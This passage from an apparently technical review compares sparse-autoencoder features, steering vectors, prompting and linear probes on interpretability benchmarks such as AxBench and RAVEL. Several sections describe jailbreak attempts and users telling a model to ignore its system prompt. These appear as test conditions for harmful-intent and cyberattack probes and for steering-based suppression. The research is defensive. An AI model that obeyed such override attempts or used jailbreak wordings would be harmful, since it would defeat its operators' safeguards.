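Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAEs but replaced the labels with tags from the Stack Exchange forums. Users there tag their own posts, which provides human labels for a large amount of text. They treated each SAE feature as a detector that counts a post as positive if the feature is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They then looked for the tag that best matched each detector.

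To measure the match, they use a calibrated F1 score. $TP$ is the number of posts with the tag that the feature detects, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of false alarms:

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag. The weight $w$ adjusts the score to what it would be if every tag occurred in a share $\pi_0$ of posts, so that scores for common and rare tags are comparable. With $w = 1$, the formula is the ordinary F1 score.

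Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false alarms heavily. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so that $w$ is about 20. One feature detects 150 of them and raises 10 false alarms, while another detects 100 and raises none. The first has the higher ordinary F1 score (0.83 to 0.67), but the second has the higher calibrated score (0.67 to 0.54). The researchers think the strict setting works because users leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. The setting favours features that are active through much of a post, which is a more reliable sign of its main topic.

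They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-label pairs. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering with these pairs came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 on several of the forums. It scored below prompting. The result also held at the held-out layer, layer 17. The same method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two scores come from different concepts. LoRA's score comes from AxBench, which fixes the concepts first and requires every method to produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen search through thousands of SAE features and many tags, then test only the combinations that fit best. If the SAE has a good baseball feature and a poor cricket feature, their test includes baseball and leaves out cricket.

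Their own results depend heavily on which concepts are used. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with AxBench's labels, possibly because Gemma understands "baseball" more easily than a long description written by a language model. LoRA might well improve too, but nobody trained it on these tags. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly criticises AxBench's concepts as very fine-grained and its test instructions as unrelated to them.

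Easier labels are only part of the explanation. On the concept score alone, SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting, whereas with the old labels it was far behind. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old labels back, those features still steered better than random ones. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so features that closely match human tags seem to affect the output more than most features do, even when they aren't selected for it. This supports the view that AxBench's SAE score reflects a typical labelled feature, and that the best features are much better.

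The choice of steering strength probably explains little of the gain. AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept, and *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author, describes the procedure that way too. Jørgensen and Hansen instead describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, and present their own use of a separate strength for each pair as a difference. The procedures actually differ in the amount of data. Jørgensen and Hansen used repeated splits of 20 instructions, with 15 to choose the strength and 5 to test it, while AxBench had only 10 in all.

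### Does the judge miss relevant answers?

Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that seem to contain the concept but got a concept score of 0. A feature labelled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. One labelled "spain" made it write a code comment in Spanish. With "cavalry", the model explained that a horse was ready to eat, and with "ornitology" (the tag's spelling), it described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird that grew up among finches.

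In the first two cases, correcting the concept score would leave the overall score at 0, because the answer also got a zero for fluency or for following the instruction. In the other two, it would raise the overall score from 0 to at least 1.

A strict judge lowers every method's scores, but it changes the ranking only if it is stricter with some methods than others. That could happen here because a prompt gives Gemma the exact label the judge checks for, while steering with a feature may produce related words instead. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish bachelor students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o mini did, but the trial gave no clear evidence of a bias towards particular methods.

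### Better training

Most of AxBench's trained vectors learned only to make answers with the concept more likely. Wu, Yu and colleagues give the training two answers to each instruction, one with the concept and one without, and teach the vector to prefer one over the other. Their method is called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). For an instruction $x$, an answer $y^c$ with the concept and an ordinary answer $y$, it computes

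$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p\,(y^c \mid x;\ h + \alpha v) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p\,(y \mid x;\ h + \alpha v)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ keeps long answers from being penalised. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the answer with the concept, such as an egg recipe full of references to baseball.

A second term, $\Delta^{-}$, trains the same direction to remove the concept. It swaps the two answers and subtracts from the hidden vector whatever positive amount already points along $v$. In the toy model from earlier, the hidden vector (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and its baseball score falls from 2 to 0. The loss is

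$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$$

where σ is the function that a probe uses to turn a score into a probability.

RePS also draws the strength α at random during training, which matters more than the preference loss. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, AxBench's supervised steering vector scored 0.024 when trained at a fixed strength. With random strengths and a wider search over training settings, it scored 0.788 with its original loss, and switching to the RePS loss raised this to 0.892.

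*HyperSteer* trains a network, which starts as a copy of Gemma, to turn written descriptions into steering vectors. The best version also takes as input the hidden vectors that the model produces for the user's request, so the steering vector changes with each request. It trained on about 16,000 descriptions, and its score on new descriptions rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training descriptions grew by the same factor.

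Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the observation that a prompt also changes hidden vectors. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of hidden vectors from the other. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods add the same amount everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns how much to add at each token $j$:

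$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_j + b)\,v$$

Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered hidden vectors resemble those the prompt produces. The best version does this at every layer.

Bao and colleagues combined their trained strength with a narrower edit in PrOSV, which changes only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

The table compares these methods at layer 20 with prompting. "Seen" means the trained methods had training examples of the concept, but the test instructions were new.

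| Method | Concepts | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | seen | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | seen | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | seen | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| PrOSV | seen | – | 0.905 |
| HyperSteer | seen | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | seen | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | unseen | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | unseen | 0.608 | 0.934 |

On seen concepts, HyperSteer ties with prompting, and PSR beats prompting. PSR's lead is small on the 9B model, and its answers on the 2B model were noticeably less relevant to the request. Editing every layer seems important, since the best single-layer vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained scored 0.618 on the 2B model and 0.903 on the 9B model.

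On unseen concepts, prompting scores about 0.15 higher than HyperSteer on both models. HyperSteer still scores higher on these concepts than ReFT-r1 does on concepts it was trained on, even though HyperSteer has only a description to work from. But the unseen concepts come from the same collection of SAE labels as the training concepts, so this is a fairly mild test of generalization. A simpler version of HyperSteer that produces one fixed vector per concept, without reading the request, scored only 0.373 and 0.633.

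Fine-tuning has also improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The learning rate for each concept was chosen using the other 499 concepts. A new steering method that beats AxBench's original LoRA score may therefore still lose to a well-tuned LoRA.

Results on larger models are mixed. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 100 concepts on two models from Google's later Gemma 3 family. Prompting beat the RePS vector by 1.486 to 1.230 on the 12B model and by 1.547 to 1.269 on the 27B model. LoRA and LoReFT, which have more trainable parameters, did worse than the single vector on both. But when Bao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV beat prompting by 1.102 to 1.060. The two studies used different model families, concept sets and methods, so we can't tell from them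 whether vectors catch up with prompting as models grow.

### What prompting offers in practice

Comparing steering with prompting is mostly fair in practice, because anyone who can edit a model's hidden vectors can also write it a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They call SAE steering a form of controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, as a causal check on whether a feature's label is right. PSR also weakens the objection that instruction training gives prompting an unfair advantage, because it shows that a vector can benefit from that training by copying what a prompt does.

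Steering has a clearer advantage when the user tries to override the system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues used either a system prompt or a steering vector to try to keep models from producing 20 kinds of content, while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734 and the prompt 0.275. The prompt did worse on the 27B model than on the 12B model, probably because the larger model is better at following instructions, including the user's. When the user didn't try to override the system prompt, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering on every model they tested.

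Heyman and Vandeputte also found that combining a prompt with PSR worked better than either alone on formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into two sections. Gemma-2-9B complied 86% of the time with a prompt, at most 72% with PSR, and 93% with both.

AxBench's lenient instruction score leaves out much of the harm that steering does to a model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues gave steered models school-level maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of them without steering and 93% when prompted to bring in an unrelated concept. It solved 79% when steered with PrOSV and 7% when steered with vectors added at every token.

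## Can they detect a concept in text they have not seen?

When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, the simplest supervised detectors do best. SAE features have performed worse than these detectors on AxBench, on a collection of 113 other datasets and on a safety task at Google DeepMind. It is less clear whether any detector works on text that differs from its training examples, and ordinary probes have a mixed record there too.

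### AxBench's detection test

AxBench tests detection on the same 500 concepts, models and layers that it uses to test steering. Each method scores about 72 new passages per concept, around half of which contain the concept. The rest include hard negatives, such as a passage in which "pitch" refers to a musical note.

Two baselines don't use Gemma's hidden vectors. In the prompt baseline, GPT-4o mini rates the presence of the concept in the passage as 0, 1 or 2. The bag-of-words baseline counts how often each word occurs and fits a logistic regression to the counts, so it ignores word order and context.

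The table shows the results of Wu and colleagues, averaged over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | – | – |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

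The AUROC differences between DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 are not statistically significant. DiffMean is the simplest of the three, so it is the obvious choice if only detection is needed.

For the last column, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages per concept, which is closer to real use because most text is not about any given concept. A baseball detector would get an F1 of 0.75 if it found 27 of 36 baseball passages with 9 false alarms, and 0.28 if it found 18 with 74 false alarms. In the balanced test, the SAE's 0.74 is a poor score because a detector that calls every passage positive gets 0.67.

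### How hard is the test?

A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, has nearly as high an AUROC as methods that read the model's hidden vectors. The synthetic passages are therefore easy to classify by vocabulary. GPT-4o mini deliberately worked the concept into the positive passages, and the words it used reveal the concept. The classifier may also pick up differences in style, since GPT-4o mini wrote the positive passages and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. But GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits how much style can help.

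When the concept is rare, the F1 score for word counts drops sharply to 0.53, while DiffMean's falls only to 0.75. Hidden vectors evidently contain useful information that word counts miss, and it matters most when a detector must avoid false alarms on thousands of passages. The prompt baseline also drops sharply, probably in part because its three-level rating cannot separate a clear case from a fairly clear one.

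SAE-A chooses the feature with the training passages instead of the published label, which raises the AUROC from SAE's 0.695 to 0.917 and closes 90% of the gap to DiffMean. For most concepts, then, the dictionary contained a good detector, but the published labels did not identify it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

This only partly defends SAEs. SAE-A needs the same labelled passages as DiffMean, which detects concepts slightly better and needs no SAE. Without labelled passages, one could use the SAE's published labels, but asking GPT-4o mini whether each passage contains the concept works far better and also needs no examples.

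Dictionaries built in other ways do at least as well as SAEs when researchers use labelled data to choose the entry. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, sorts hidden vectors into clusters as they arrive. A vector that points in nearly the same direction as the first member of an existing cluster joins it, and any other vector starts a new cluster. For each AxBench concept, Rumbelow picks the cluster that best separates the training passages, as SAE-A does with features. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the best version has 5,796 clusters and an AUROC of 0.937. SAE-A scores 0.911 with 16,384 features, and DiffMean and the probe both score 0.946. Building the clusters took about a thousandth as much text as training the SAE.

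The AUROC of 0.937 is the best of ten versions, so it is slightly inflated. A much coarser version, with only 226 clusters to choose from, still reached 0.889. If 226 rough clusters can detect 500 different concepts that well, a method does not need to be very precise to do well on AxBench's detection test.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses a different set of labelled texts to compare trained sparse features with the raw coordinates that the training started from. The paper uses labels to choose the best single feature or coordinate for each class. The raw coordinates scored higher in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUROC.

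### A fair chance for SAE probes

The concepts that a language model has written about on request may be unlike any that a user wants to detect. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays baseball.

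The researchers expected probes on SAE features to do worse than probes on the full hidden vector when clean data were plentiful, because an SAE's reconstruction of that vector leaves something out. They hoped SAE probes would do better when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn a chance pattern in the training set.

Their SAE probe works in three steps:

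1. Run each text through Gemma-2-9B and take the last token's hidden vector at layer 20.
2. Pass it through an SAE and find the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those features alone.

The baselines use the hidden vectors directly. They are logistic regression, regression on principal components (the directions along which the data vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

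With so many probes, some SAE version will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They pick the best baseline for each dataset on validation data and record its test AUROC. Then they add the SAE probes to the pool, pick again and record the new test AUROC:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines and SAE probes}) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines})$$

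Suppose logistic regression gets 0.95 on both validation and test data for the baseball dataset, while an SAE probe gets 0.96 on validation data and 0.93 on test data. The researcher will pick the SAE probe because of its higher validation score, and will score 0.02 lower on test data than with logistic regression. Δ therefore measures how much the researcher would gain from having SAEs available, taking into account the risk of choosing an SAE probe when logistic regression would do better.

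| Condition | Range | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 balanced training examples | picked for 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | no average gain |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | worse than logistic regression on average |
| Shifted test data | 8 altered datasets | often worse than logistic regression |

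In the last two conditions, the validation data cannot guide the choice because they also have wrong labels or lack the shift, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. They repeated the first four conditions on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage for SAEs.

SAE probes did have some individual successes. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature responded to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the official labels. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three large language models judged about 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, which clearly beat logistic regression. The single feature probably did best because it has almost no freedom to learn the errors in its training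 labels. Over all the sentences, the three methods were about equally accurate.

### How an apparent advantage disappeared

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

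They then gave the baseline access to the whole text too, with an attention probe. It learns one vector $q$ to decide which tokens matter and another, $v$, to detect the concept:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}}$$

The weights $a_t$ add up to 1, so the score $s$ is an average over tokens that counts the relevant ones more. In a long match report that mentions baseball once, the probe can put most of its weight on that mention. With this baseline in the pool, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages are rough, since they correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets the paper reports results for. Still, most of the apparent gain came from reading more tokens, not from the SAE.

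Kantamneni and Engels describe the same pattern in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. An earlier post of theirs was more favourable to SAEs, but some of the gains it reported on noisy data disappeared once they chose between methods using validation data instead of taking the best test score.

Newer SAEs have not clearly changed the outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a new training objective and tests it with probes on 113 labelled tasks. On one small model, probes using five features from an SAE trained this way did very slightly worse than probes using five features from an ordinary SAE.

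### When the test text differs from the training text

Kantamneni and colleagues made the shifted datasets by translating some texts, altering names, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The feature does not activate on the French phrase at all, so it mostly detected an English expression rather than the concept in its description.

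Choosing features by their descriptions did little to fix this. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, and kept only the top one. That raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for an entailment task. The feature o1 ranked last for the living-room task, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight in French, at 0.65.

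In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether probes can detect that a user wants help to cause harm. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of kinds not used in training. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others contained a harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

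| | Training | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only sound toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | four, including role play and a computer-generated suffix | two others |
| Innocent requests about harmful text | count the words; ignore one listed instruction | repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes with 5 or more SAE features came close on familiar prompts, and those with about 20 fitted the training set, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the SAE probes would do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

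They also checked whether the SAEs were simply unsuited to chat, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden vectors also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals. The SAE therefore loses relevant information before any features are selected, so limiting the number of features is not the whole problem.

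The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because they helped expose a flaw in the data, and fixing it also helped the linear probe. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the team noticed because one of the best SAE features responded to question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. Without that cleaning, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

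The team announced in the same update that it was giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research. Its reasons included this experiment, AxBench, the 113-dataset study, disappointing attempts to remove knowledge from models, and known defects of SAEs. It planned instead to study how models change during further training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool and still expected them to help with debugging.

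Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They tested for answerability, which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, to find single SAE features that detect answerability and to train linear probes. At layer 31 of Gemma 2, the best features were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, and the probes were about 90% accurate.

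Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. Some features matched the probe on another set of passages with questions. Several features and the probe all did well on equations with missing variables. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be a celebrity, a few features did well and the probe did badly.

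A user could not easily have made use of those successes, because the search on SQuAD did not find the good features that existed at layer 20 for several of the other datasets. Combining features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Both methods did much worse when Heindrich and colleagues trained on the yes-or-no questions instead.

The linear probes may have performed differently because of their training data. DeepMind's probe was trained on four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of innocent request, so it had to learn something that these had in common. The answerability probe was trained on a single dataset with one style of question.

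### Why might the SAEs have lost?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes what DeepMind's result shows. He argues that even an SAE that split hidden vectors perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. He thinks the experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He would accept a test in which people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. The living-room experiment was a small test of this kind, with o1 choosing the features instead of people, and its gains were modest.

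A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post argues that if the model builds "front-page headline" out of fifty simpler ideas, a perfect SAE will have fifty features for it, and a probe that uses only 16 of them will miss most of the concept. Ordinary logistic regression can use all fifty. The model may also represent a concept cleanly at a layer other than the one tested.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind and the 113-dataset work, replied to Marks that he would have accepted a narrow loss. He thinks a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because "harmful intent" is not a single concept for the model or because the SAE is bad at finding it.

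Artificial data with known features can separate these two explanations. On such data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.974 for linear probes, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. A mismatch between human concepts and the model's own cannot explain that gap. But the features were designed to be linear and the probes had over a million labelled examples, so we cannot infer from this result how much of DeepMind's gap has the same cause.

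The detection tests all start with a known concept, so they count against using SAEs to act on known concepts but not against using them to discover unknown ones. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs lies in discovery, and accept that they may be weaker for acting on known concepts.

### How far can ordinary probes be trusted?

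Work from 2026 gives no reason to reverse the ranking, but it suggests that linear probes generalise less well than they seemed to. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another, especially when the answers were long. A new probe trained on the second task could still do well there, so the information was still present but in a different direction.

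Probes can also fail on new text because they have learned accidental cues. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes graded the writing of language learners. On collections of texts they had not been trained on, their agreement with the true grades fell by 37.9%, and their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The probes seem to have partly learned which language and topic went with which grade.

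Probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, a baseball probe might be trained only on stories set in America and then tested on one set in Japan. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and SAEs can fail in such cases when a model represents more concepts in its hidden vectors than those vectors have dimensions. It proposes keeping the idea of a sparse dictionary but replacing the SAE's one-step encoder with a separate search on each input for the few features that best explain it.

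Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it put probes into its own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The 2025 experiment on harmful intent could not have revealed this failure because its designers avoided jailbreaks that made prompts much longer.

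Averaging is one reason for the failure. Suppose 20 tokens of a prompt describe an attack and score 5 each, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000. Attention probes had a different problem and raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe, MultiMax, that takes the highest score in the text:

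$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_t\,(v_k \cdot y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token's hidden vector after a small neural network has processed it, and each of the $H$ vectors $v_k$ can detect a different sign of an attack. In the example, a single vector gives a score of 5 at either length. A variant averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training on long prompts would also have worked, but it would have taken more than ten times the resources.

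The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked better still, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. The probes still do little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

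## Can they separate one fact about an entity from the others?

Detection and steering tests usually test one concept at a time, so they can miss a direction that carries several concepts together. RAVEL tests for this problem with facts about cities, people and things. For example, a model's hidden vector for "Paris" encodes the city's continent and language, and a method has to change one without changing the other. On Llama2-7B, methods trained on the effects of their own edits did best, while SAE features scored about the same as making no edit.

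### One edit, two checks

Suppose a method proposes a feature that holds a city's continent. The test has three steps:

1. Run "Tokyo is a large city" through the model and record the feature's value at "Tokyo".
2. Run "Paris is in the continent of", replace the feature's value at "Paris" with Tokyo's, and let the model continue. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

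Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention. Unlike steering, it has no strength to tune, because the new value comes from another input.

In the toy model from earlier, suppose the continent feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden vectors are (2, 1) for Paris and (1, 8) for Tokyo. Paris scores 2 along the continent direction and Tokyo scores 7. Moving Paris along this direction until it also scores 7 gives (5, 5). Paris scores 1 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), both before and after the edit, while Tokyo scores −4. If the perpendicular direction carries the language, the model should still answer French.

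Real features usually span many directions. If the rows of $W$ are $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, $h_b$ is the hidden vector from the base prompt (Paris) and $h_s$ the one from the source prompt (Tokyo), the edit is

$$\tilde{h} = h_b + W^{\top}W\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Huang and colleagues score it in two ways. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about another attribute for which the answer stays correct for the base, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is their average:

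$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \frac{\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}}{2}$$

Suppose a continent feature changes the continent answer as intended in 70% of cases. The country answer stays the same in 90% of cases, language in 80%, latitude and longitude in 95% each, and timezone in 60%. The Cause score is then 70%, the Iso score is 84% and the Disentangle score is 77%.

A method that makes no edit gets an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near 0%, so its Disentangle score is almost 50%. A Disentangle score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a method partly succeeds at separating facts.

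### The facts and the splits

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,552 | country, continent, language, timezone, latitude, longitude | 150 |
| Nobel laureates | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 100 |
| Verbs | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 60 |
| Physical objects | 563 | category, colour, size, texture | 60 |
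| Occupations | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Huang and colleagues use only entities and templates on which the model is nearly always right. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities and an accuracy of 94% to 97%, depending on the entity type. If the model can't correctly name Tokyo's continent, Tokyo's hidden vector has no correct answer to copy. If the model already places Paris in Asia, the answer "Asia" after the edit doesn't show that the edit worked.

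RAVEL has two splits that test different things, one with new entities and one with new prompt templates. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7. The probes were almost perfect on every attribute with new templates, but with new entities their accuracy was 96% for continent, 78% for country and 1% for a laureate's birth year. A probe trained on Marie Curie can learn to recognise her and give the year from its training data. To predict a new laureate's birth year, it needs a pattern that holds across people, and there may not be one.

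### How each method picks its feature

Huang and colleagues applied every method to the hidden vector at the last token of the entity's name, since the model has processed the whole name by then.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and the SAE find their features without labels. PCA's features are the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most, and the SAE's are the entries in its dictionary. A linear classifier then learns to predict the continent from these features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The features that keep a large weight together form the "continent feature".

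The adversarial probe trains two learners with opposing goals. One removes a subspace from the hidden vector, and the other predicts the continent from what remains. The subspace whose removal worsens the prediction most becomes the feature. Like the classifier for PCA and the SAE, this method learns where the information is but is not trained on the effects of changing it.

Differential binary masking (DBM) does learn from its edits. It chooses which of the 4,096 entries to copy from Tokyo to Paris, using a mask $m$ with one number per entry:

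$$\tilde{h} = (1-m)\odot h_b + m\odot h_s$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The numbers in the mask start between 0 and 1 so that training can adjust them gradually, and they end up close to 0 or 1. Training rewards masks that make the model answer "Asia" and penalises masks that copy many entries.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) has the same goal but can copy any directions, including ones that combine many entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it as a replacement for brute-force search. If $x_b$ is the base prompt and $y_s$ the source's answer, DAS adjusts $W$ to minimise

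$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = -\log p\,\big(y_s \mid x_b;\; h_b \leftarrow h_b + W^{\top}W(h_s - h_b)\big)$$

This objective does not penalize side effects. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, a subspace that encoded whether one word entails another turned out to consist of representations of the words themselves.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term in their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS. For each of the other attributes, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}$ is the same kind of loss, with the base's own answer as the target:

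$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \text{average of } \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}} \text{ over the other attributes}$$

For the continent feature, training now rewards "Asia" in answer to the continent question and "French" in answer to the language question.

### Results on Llama2-7B

The first two columns of scores show Disentangle averaged over the five entity types. The last two split the result for unseen cities into Cause and Iso. All scores are percentages.

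| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates | Cities: Cause | Cities: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Copy the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |

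The four methods that learn from their own edits score highest on unseen entities. PCA does no better than copying Tokyo's whole hidden vector. The SAE's average score is close to that of making no edit, and for some attributes it has little effect. Its language feature changed the language of unseen cities only 5% of the time and left the other answers correct 92% of the time. Its country feature changed the country 70% of the time but left the other answers correct only 40% of the time.

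The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes RAVEL's questions about cities as a task. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) added a random subspace to this task for comparison. For the continent attribute in Gemma-2-2B, the random subspace scored 61% on average across layers, compared with 64% for SAE features and 75% for DAS. It probably scored this well because many pairs of cities share a continent, so the original answer is often still correct.

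The SAE in the original test had two disadvantages. Huang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, while Chanin later trained SAEs on as many as 1.5 billion tokens. Huang's team also picked the SAE's features with a classifier, and AxBench has since shown that features chosen for detection often steer poorly.

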